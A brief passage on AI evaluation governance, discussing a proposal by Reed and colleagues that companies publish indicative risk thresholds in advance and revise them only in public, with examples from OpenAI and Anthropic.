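Companies may resist registering firm thresholds because they weigh many kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be justified while the science is immature. They suggest that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, which it could later revise. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally in 2025, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, although neither publicly explained how it would combine different results into a verdict. A company could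 still revise its published thresholds for convenience, but it would have to do so in public, next to the original version and the score that prompted the change.
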